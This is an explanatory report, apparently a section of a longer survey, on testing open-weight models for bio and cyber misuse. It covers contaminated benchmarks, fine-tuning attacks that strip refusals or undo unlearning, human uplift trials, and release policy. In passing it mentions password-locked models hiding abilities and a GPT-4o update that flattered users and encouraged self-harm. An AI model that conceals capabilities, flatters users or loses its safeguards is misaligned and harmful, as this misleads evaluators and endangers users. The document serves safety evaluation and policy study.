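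For skills, testing on new problems makes it harder to tell whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it, because worked examples can teach a method that also solves those problems. The best evidence may then be how little training the model needed, since one worked solution can't teach a model to program. Greenblatt and colleagues could also use the password to check that the model already had the ability. They point out that studies of safety-trained models often leave unclear whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or restores it.

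### Common faults and their remedies

Questions from a published test can end up in a model's training data, so a high score may mean the model memorized the answers. Test writers can reduce this risk by writing new questions and restricting who sees them. SecureBio gives BioTIER's prompts only to developers and verified researchers who request them. Keeping some questions private, as WMDP does with 122, also helps, because a model that does much better on the public questions has probably seen them.

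A model with a browser can also look up the answers. When Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss, they blocked sites that had the source procedures for ProtocolQA. For the hacking puzzles, they blocked websites that o3 listed as having solutions, and most pages that named a puzzle or contained its hidden text. They didn't see the model cheat.

Fine-tuning can make a test unreliable if the training data overlaps with the test questions. OpenAI used WMDP's biology and chemistry questions to train the modified gpt-oss, so a WMDP score for that model would have meant little. OpenAI also trained the hacking version on the easier school and university puzzles, so it did not report that version's scores on them.

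Training data can also overlap with test questions in less obvious ways. Li and colleagues published a collection of biology papers for unlearning, which included papers they had used to write WMDP's questions. Che and colleagues used WMDP's biology collections in their fine-tuning attacks, so the attacks may have taught the models some answers as well as revealing answers they already knew. The effect is probably small, since a single update on 64 examples raised scores by more than 25 points for models trained with six of the eight unlearning methods. An evaluator can check for overlap by searching the training data for the questions and their sources, and can test its effect by repeating the attack with unrelated text, as Che and colleagues also did.

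Weak attacks make a safeguard look stronger than it is. Li and colleagues tested their unlearning method with an automated search for prompts, using one biology question and one cybersecurity question. The search found prompts that worked on the original model within 50 steps, but the model that had undergone unlearning still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours. Che and colleagues later fine-tuned a model treated with RMU, a method they credit to Li and colleagues' paper, and its biology score rose from 26% to 57%.

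The remedy is to try several kinds of attack, tune each one, and have outsiders run some of their own. A few well-chosen attacks may cover most of what a longer list would find. In experiments by Che and colleagues, three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well 11 attacks worked. Evaluators should also agree on how to measure the attacker's effort. Casper and colleagues note that it can be measured in tokens, training steps, computation or human work, which makes results hard to compare.

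Models can exploit shortcuts in multiple-choice tests, such as always choosing the longest answer. Evaluators can drop the questions that can be answered with such shortcuts, as O'Brien and colleagues did. They can also require the model to select every correct statement, as in the virology test. With five statements there are 32 possible combinations, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on a four-option question.

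Asking for written answers removes the multiple-choice options, but the answers then need grading. Wallace and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade answers to ProtocolQA. A model grader can make mistakes, so experts should grade a sample of the same answers and check how often their grades match the grader's.

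## Measuring how much a person gains

A model can beat experts on every test in the last section without making anyone more able to do harm. Its user may not know what to ask, may believe a wrong answer, or may understand the answer but lack the skill to act on it. The user might also be able to find the same information with a quick web search. To measure how much a person gains, researchers randomly assign participants to use either the model or something else, then give everyone the same task. Random assignment should make the groups otherwise similar, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the model.

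### The gain depends on the comparison

There are two simple ways to express uplift:

absolute uplift = p(model) − p(comparison)

relative uplift = p(model) / p(comparison)

Here p(model) is the share of people who succeed with the model, and p(comparison) is the share who succeed with whatever the other group has. Suppose that 30% of beginners can make good croissants with a new cooking assistant (all the numbers are invented):

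| What the comparison group has | Its success rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 28 points | 15 |
| The internet | 20% | 10 points | 1.5 |
| The internet and an older assistant | 28% | 2 points | 1.07 |

All three rows are correct, but the first is of little use for judging risk, since almost anyone planning harm can at least search the web. Comparing the assistant with the internet and with an older assistant shows what it adds to a search engine and to the tools people already have, respectively.

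Ratios can mislead when success is rare. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% triples the success rate but adds only two successes per thousand attempts. It therefore helps to report the difference and the number of people who succeeded alongside the ratio.

Organisations use the word "uplift" inconsistently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), RAND has used it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Security Institute has focused on what bad actors could do. OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next, which need not involve people.

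### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a biology laboratory. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted five tasks that used harmless materials to imitate the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

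Seventy-six participants could use the internet but no AI tools. The other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone got safety training and a four-hour introduction to using language models, but no instructions for the tasks. They had to work out a method and choose the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

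The trial's main measure, chosen before it began, was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The absolute uplift, the difference between these rates, was −1.4 percentage points, and the relative uplift, their ratio, was 0.79. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

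The group with models did better on four of the five separate tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

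Because so few people finished the central tasks, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three central tasks, the estimate was 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. The combined analysis uses more of the data, but the researchers hadn't planned it in advance, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be. A modest gain is most likely, but no gain is also possible.

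The evidence is mixed on whether the effect was so small because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that is hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a written answer can't. But more people managed to grow cells than the researchers had expected, even without models, although this task was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

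Bad advice was also a problem. Hong and colleagues found that the models often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez and colleagues describe a later analysis of the participants' conversations by SecureBio and RAND, which also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. They report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice. The trial's result may therefore be out of date, although only another trial can show whether better advice leads to more success in the laboratory.

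### Larger gains at a desk

Novices gained much more in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study of biology problems solved on a computer. The study had 57 participants and used models of about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with models and with only the internet. The other 47 had a scientific background and could program, and each typically did one long task under one of the two conditions. The longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

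Accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them, an absolute uplift of about 12 points and a relative uplift of about 3.4. The paper says that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio:

odds ratio = [p(model) / (1 − p(model))] / [p(comparison) / (1 − p(comparison))]

An odds ratio always makes a gain look larger than the ratio of success rates does, especially when success is common. For example, a rise from 50% to 80% multiplies the success rate by 1.6 but gives an odds ratio of 4.

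On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without language models and 27.7% with them, compared with 22.2% for experts. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On a molecular biology test, for instance, they scored 49.2% alone and 25.3% with a novice.

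Developers have also run trials in which people write plans. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes several in which participants had up to two days to plan how someone might acquire a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with the Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes than those with only the internet.

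These groups had only 8 to 10 people each, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). As of July 2025, the institute listed no human trials for six other major developers. The list seems to leave out older work, since Hong and colleagues cite a trial that OpenAI published in 2024.

A more recent Anthropic trial compared Claude Mythos Preview with earlier models. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the model's system card, reports that people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using Claude Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. People did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, so some of these differences may be due to chance or to who took part.

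People gain more from a model on written tasks than in the laboratory partly because they can pass on the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues found signs that answers from participants who had a model often contained text the model had written. In a laboratory, a novice has to carry out a long series of steps, and one wrong ingredient can ruin the rest. A written plan can also get a good grade and still fail in practice, which is partly why Anthropic calls its text-based trials "imperfect proxies" for real situations.

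Much of the gain may also come from models helping people find information. On one long virology task, people with models did no better than people without them (53.4% against 58.2%). The researchers suspect this was because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to look for it. This is weak evidence, because they also accidentally left out part of the task's instructions.

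### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to complete the central tasks, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. Only nine of the 153 participants succeeded. The researchers calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting that effect.

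That chance is called the trial's power. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with no more than a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no real effect. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates in the two groups, 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. To detect a rise from 5% to 10%, a trial needs

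n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025 ≈ 430

people in each group, or 860 in total. A rise from 5% to 20% would take only about 72 per group, but a rise from 5% to 7.5% would take almost 1,500. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a stricter limit of 0.5% on false alarms for new claims, which would increase the 430 to about 730.

Small trials therefore can't rule out effects that matter. If a model gives each person a 10% chance of success, there is a 35% chance that nobody in a group of ten will succeed. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and saw no sign of uplift, but everyone, including the people without a model, did surprisingly well on the basic tasks, which left little room for a model to help. The results also gave no indication of how few people would finish the harder tasks a year later.

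Larger trials are possible. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, tested 573 consultants on data science tasks outside their skills. Those with ChatGPT scored higher on three tasks, though they didn't match expert data scientists. Laboratory work costs more. The trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to a co-author writing for METR (2026). At that rate, a trial with 860 people would cost almost $11 million, though the true figure would probably be lower because most of the costs are fixed.

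*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe in detail how AI changes what people do, and that formal tests of whether uplift occurred don't make sense in such studies. Detailed records are useful, since the participants' conversations showed how often the models had been wrong. But a description of ten people can't show whether a model raises the success rate from 5% to 10% or leaves it unchanged, which a regulator may need to know.

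### Separating the effects of fine-tuning

A trial that compares a modified model only with the internet can't tell how much of the gain comes from the modification. Four groups would make this possible:

| Tools | What the comparison with the row above measures |
|---|---|
| Internet only | (starting point) |
| Internet and the original model | The help available from the model as released |
| Internet and the model without refusals | The effect of removing refusals |
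| Internet and the model without refusals, with added knowledge | The effect of the added knowledge |

Suppose the success rates were 5%, 6%, 12% and 14%. Of the 9-point gain, 1 point would come from the original model, 6 from removing its refusals, and 2 from the added knowledge. A developer with these results would have more reason to work on making refusals harder to remove than on filtering the pretraining data.

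An ordinary model has no reason to refuse harmless stand-in tasks, so the researchers could use a model that refuses a harmless subject, like the cooking assistant trained never to discuss desserts. Participants could try to bake a pastry that depends on a bakery's secret method. The original assistant would refuse to help, and the version without refusals would offer general advice about pastry. Only the version with added knowledge could explain the secret method.

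Keeping the method off the internet would imitate information that is hard to get. To imitate knowledge that is public but scattered, the researchers could put the method on an obscure website. They could also give a fifth group the bakery's documents and the model without refusals. If that group did as well as people with the fine-tuned model, the training would have added nothing beyond what the documents provide.

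Researchers should also give the two modified models the same amount of training, using unrelated text for the one that isn't learning the method, because fine-tuning can change a model's general competence. They should keep the models fixed for the whole trial, unlike in the trial by Hong and colleagues, where participants got access to GPT-5 on day 28. Researchers should check whether people in the internet group are secretly using AI, as four of the 76 in that trial said they occasionally had.

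With 430 people in each of the four groups, the trial would need 1,720 participants, or more if the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Without that correction, it would cost about $21 million at the laboratory trial's price per participant, though a trial in a kitchen should be much cheaper.

No published trial appears to have used this design. Anthropic's planning trials compared the internet with a model whose safeguards were off, so they can't separate the effect of removing the safeguards from the effect of the model itself. Hong and colleagues also had no group that used the models with their filters on.

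Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing the original models. They report that 89.6% of the participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards, so removing refusals might have added little for those models and tasks. There also seems to be no public trial of how much people gain from a model fine-tuned on dangerous knowledge it previously lacked. OpenAI studied its modified gpt-oss mainly by scoring the model's own answers.

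### Safety and secrecy

Nobody can ethically run a trial in which people try to make a real weapon, so the tasks have to be substitutes. Hong and colleagues used harmless materials and biologically unrelated tasks, so that completing all of them would not produce anything dangerous. An ethics board approved the trial, and a group of advisers in biosecurity, virology and national security weighed the risks of publishing the results before authorising it. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative in that group.

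These precautions also made the trial less realistic. Participants didn't have to find and buy materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the tasks into one project. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting such evaluations, warns that it is difficult to design a task that represents the dangerous ability well, or to tell how well a given task does so.

Participants' answers in planning trials can themselves be hazardous, so researchers may have to withhold the best plans and the detailed grading rules. Outsiders then cannot check the grades. Zhang and colleagues published overall results without operational details. They argue that hiding the results altogether would leave governments less prepared.

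Trials of modified models also carry the risk that a copy leaks. Researchers can reduce this risk by letting participants use the model only through the researchers' own servers, but still have to protect the weights.

Participants might also keep dangerous skills after a study ends. Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that, after their experiment, consultants were better at answering technical questions without ChatGPT. If that holds more widely, people would lose most of the gain when they lose access to the model. But eight weeks of laboratory practice presumably teaches people more than a short data science exercise.

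### From advice to harm

Even a large gain on a laboratory task is only part of what an attacker would need. In an interview with RAND, Steph Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long path. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon, and release it. She says testing the risk from beginning to end is very hard, so researchers rely on snapshots of particular parts.

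A simple calculation shows how a snapshot can mislead. Suppose a project has four steps, and someone who attempts it has a 50%, 20%, 10% and 30% chance of completing them in turn:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003

The overall chance is 0.3%. If a model doubles the chance of completing one step, the overall chance doubles, but only to 0.6%. If it multiplies the chance at every step by 1.4, the overall chance rises to about 1.15%, almost four times the original, though a trial of any single step would have measured a relative uplift of only 1.4. But if the person cannot get the materials, even perfect advice about the other steps makes no difference.

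The total risk also depends on how many people try to cause harm. Guerra raises the possibility that a model could motivate someone to do so, and a model might also make a difficult project seem achievable. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people with models were more confident in their answers than people without them, but when they said they were 100% confident, they scored about 45% on average. Misplaced confidence could lead more people to try, or cause them to fail by following bad advice. Trials like these can't measure how many people would try, because researchers recruit and pay the participants.

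## Deciding whether a release adds risk

A developer must use test scores and trial results to decide whether to publish a model's weights, and can't undo publication. Absolute risk is how dangerous the model is against a fixed standard, while marginal risk is only the danger that its release adds. A model can have high absolute risk and almost no marginal risk if an equally dangerous model is already available online.

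### How OpenAI decided on gpt-oss

OpenAI considered both kinds of risk. It used the High level in its Preparedness Framework as its fixed standard, and concluded that even the maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss had not reached it. For marginal risk, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without a browser. They concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance what open models could do. OpenAI says these findings contributed to its decision to release the model, along with threat models and available safeguards.

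OpenAI was stricter with gpt-oss than with its hosted products. Only weeks earlier, it had launched ChatGPT Agent even though it was treating that model as High in biology. Tse and colleagues explain that safeguards and access limits reduce some of the risk from a hosted model, so a developer planning to publish weights should become concerned at a lower level of capability. Their framework has "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings. They set the margin of safety by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could withstand the harm.

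Wallace and colleagues emphasized marginal risk more than OpenAI had in earlier releases because a developer can do so little once the weights are out. That reason isn't very convincing, since being unable to undo a release makes any mistake permanent, including a mistake about marginal risk. A better argument is that if an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding gpt-oss doesn't remove that ability and mainly deprives legitimate users.

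However, comparing test scores can miss some of the risk a release adds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. gpt-oss could add this risk even if it is no more capable than its rivals, because OpenAI trained it with its latest safety methods, which it presumably also uses for its closed models.

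### Many small steps

The main objection to relying on marginal risk is that a series of open-weight releases could gradually reach a High or Critical level without any one release making a clear jump. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 on some test, and the best open model scores 40. Every developer publishes a model only if it scores no more than 3 points above the best open model so far. After seven releases, the best open model can score 61, even though each developer can truthfully say that its own release added little.

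Measurement error makes the problem worse. Some of the confidence intervals in OpenAI's tests were several points wide, so a real gain of 3 points could look like no gain. One remedy would be to keep the fixed limit of 60 and also compare each new model with the best open model from a year or two earlier, which would make the accumulated change easier to see.

The baseline has risen considerably since the gpt-oss decision. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, which found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks and refused none of them. CAISI reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive operations in the government tests described earlier. A developer who repeated OpenAI's comparison now could publish a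 far more capable model than gpt-oss and still report a small marginal risk.

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticise OpenAI for relying on a "moving target" and its own internal framework, without external oversight, when it decided to release gpt-oss. Outside reviewers did examine OpenAI's methods, but they had no say in whether it released the model. Özcan and colleagues add that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

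### What developers test before a release

Researchers broadly agree that developers should test what harm an open-weight model could do after malicious fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) and the framework by Tse and colleagues both state that a worst-case assessment requires this analysis.

Few developers seem to have adapted their evaluations to open-weight models. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review published by RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices were largely designed for closed models and fail to account for the distinct risks of open ones. They propose what they call proportional evaluation, and they checked how developers had evaluated the open-weight models released from the start of 2025 to April 2026. Of 37 model families, only one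 met all four of the approaches numbered PE1 to PE4, and most met none. A family that fails isn't necessarily dangerous, since some of the 37 may be too weak to do much harm.

Companies' own safety policies vary as widely, so one company can release a model that another would consider too dangerous. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta released what was then its most advanced open-weight series without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, which didn't commit it to publishing one. Mistral had published a way to moderate what users send to its models, but no further capability tests.

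Steph Guerra of RAND, whose team tested tampered open-weight models, says that obtaining a highly capable open-weight model and removing its safeguards is "within reach of many capable actors". She didn't name the models her team tested or give their scores, so her account is better evidence that tampering is easy than that the resulting models are dangerous.

### The European rule on modified models

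The European Union's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, normally the company that developed it and put it on the market. A person or company that modifies someone else's model can also become a provider, but only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* as of April 2026.

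The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, though it bases its enforcement on them. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a legal blog, describes the one-third figure as a presumption. The underlying test, which the Commission applies case by case, is whether someone has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In the guidelines, the Commission predicts that few current modifications will reach the threshold.

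The modifications in the earlier sections show how far below it most harmful fine-tuning falls:

distance below the line = (original training compute / 3) / compute used for the modification

| Modification | Original training (operations) | Modification (operations) | Distance below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing an 8-billion-parameter model's refusals | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 24 million times |
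| Teaching the same model the history of Marrowby | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 480,000 times |
| The longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* | 2.3 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 600 times |
| Training an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens about Wikipedia | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 × 10²² | 12 times |
| Spending $1 million on fine-tuning gpt-oss | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 2 times |

The 8-billion-parameter rows use the training compute of Qwen3-8B. The refusal row is based on half a million training tokens in total, a high estimate for 100 short examples. The *Deep Ignorance* row is calculated by applying the compute rule to the token counts O'Brien and colleagues reported. The gpt-oss row is a rough estimate because it is converted from chip-hours to operations using the speed and price assumed earlier.

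Only the attacker OpenAI imagined comes close to the threshold at which someone who modifies a model becomes a provider under European law. That attacker would cross it by spending a little over $2 million on training itself. This would have little practical effect, because the Commission limits the modifier's duties to documenting the changes and the new training data, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to comply.

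Someone who doesn't know the original model's compute and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. According to the law firm Freshfields, this is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The Wikipedia training exceeds the lower threshold, about 3.3 × 10²², which would apply if nobody could estimate the original model's compute, but it falls well short of the threshold for Qwen3-8B, whose compute is known.

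The one-third rule is meant to spare ordinary businesses the full duties of a model developer, and it seems to do that well. It is a poor measure of danger, because some of the most worrying changes also take the least compute. European law therefore has to rely mainly on the original developer to anticipate harmful modifications.

If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must conduct adversarial tests and reduce the risks it finds, even if the model is open source. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines since 2 August 2026. It presumes systemic risk when total training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, and gpt-oss used less than a third of that amount, according to the rough estimate in the table. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but without such a decision, the test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss would probably have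 been voluntary. The FAQ doesn't specify that adversarial testing must include fine-tuning a model for harm.

### The dispute over open weights

A public argument began in July 2026 after reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and 22 other companies published an open letter defending open weights (Lichtenberg, Fortune, 2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). By 3 August, the letter had more than 270 signatories.

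In the letter, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the companies accept that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue for openness partly on the grounds that, if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need similarly capable models to detect and simulate attacks. Hugging Face relied on open models to investigate its own break-in, which supports this argument.

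The companies also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They say open weights let many more people look for flaws and develop safeguards, and the research record gives this argument considerable support. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, identified eight broad uses of AI models in research, of which five require access to the weights and two more mostly require it. Nearly all the tests of safeguards against tampering described in earlier sections also used open weights, including those that exposed weaknesses in published defences.

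Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied a few days later that his company had never advocated a ban. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agrees that they strengthen competition and give customers more control. He argues that banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't prevent misuse, because the likely misusers aren't legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and says this would work only if China took part.

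Amodei disagrees with the companies about who benefits from wide access. He worries that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. His example of such a defence is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

Both sides may be right about different fields. A defender who finds a software flaw can sometimes fix it within days, but a vaccine has to go through trials, manufacture and distribution. We therefore can't infer much about biology from evidence that open models help defend computer networks. Amodei wants rigorous testing before release to settle such questions, but testing a model can measure only how much it helps an attacker, not how quickly hospitals or software users would respond.

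Both sides have commercial interests, which are a reason to check their claims but not to dismiss them. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

US policy doesn't yet seem to match what Amodei proposes. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that little is known about the Trump administration's voluntary safety review, but that it apparently excludes open-weight models.

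Other researchers put the most weight on the permanence of a release. A company that keeps a model closed can still open it later, but it can't undo a release. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

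A flaw in a released model can do more harm if the developer can't withdraw the model. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new model has a flaw that would cause 10 units of harm a month. If the developer withdraws the model after one month, the expected harm is 0.1 units. If people keep using it for three years, the expected harm is 3.6 units, 36 times as much. The true difference may be smaller, because attackers might switch to better models before the three years are up, but that only reduces the harm if the newer models are safer.

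Waiting for proof of harm is also risky because a release can't be undone. The companies want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but by the time someone demonstrates a harm, the weights are already in circulation. Özcan and colleagues instead propose tiers that require developers to provide stronger evidence of safety before opening more capable models. In some high-stakes fields, only verified users might get the weights. Casper and colleagues similarly suggest releasing a model in stages, so the developer can watch how people use it while it still has some control. Both approaches delay the benefits of openness, and a verified user could still leak a copy.

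### Protection outside the model

Some researchers would put more of the protection at later steps toward an attack, such as obtaining biological materials. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence is dangerous and who is asking for it, a practice called gene-synthesis screening. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan and colleagues recommend stricter screening as AI makes expert knowledge easier to get.

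Guerra and her colleagues at RAND set out a broader plan in August 2026. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* describes nine measures that limit access to dangerous information and materials, detect misuse early, and deter attacks. Deterrence depends partly on being able to respond quickly and identify who was responsible. Guerra argues in her interview with RAND that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but wouldn't slow a state with a weapons program, whereas early detection and attribution might.

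The best argument for such measures is that they work no matter which model an attacker uses, including models that can no longer be recalled. In the four-step example in the last section, a model that multiplied the chance of success at every step by 1.4 raised the overall chance from 0.3% to about 1.15%. If one of those steps is obtaining materials, screening that cut the chance of completing it by three quarters would lower the overall chance to about 0.29%, slightly below the original 0.3%. Real screening might be much less effective, particularly if some suppliers don't take part.

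Tse and colleagues include society's resilience in their assessment, so better screening and detection could justify publishing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous. A developer who relied on these protections would need evidence that they work in every country where people can download the weights.

Limiting access to biological data can also hinder research. Guerra notes that much of this data is freely available because scientists use it for discovery and medicine, and she favours tiered access that would keep the most easily misused datasets open to legitimate researchers. Hacking has no close equivalent to a DNA supplier, since an attacker may need only a computer and a network connection. Protection against hacking depends more on finding and fixing flaws before someone exploits them, and the companies' argument for giving defenders open models is most persuasive for this work.
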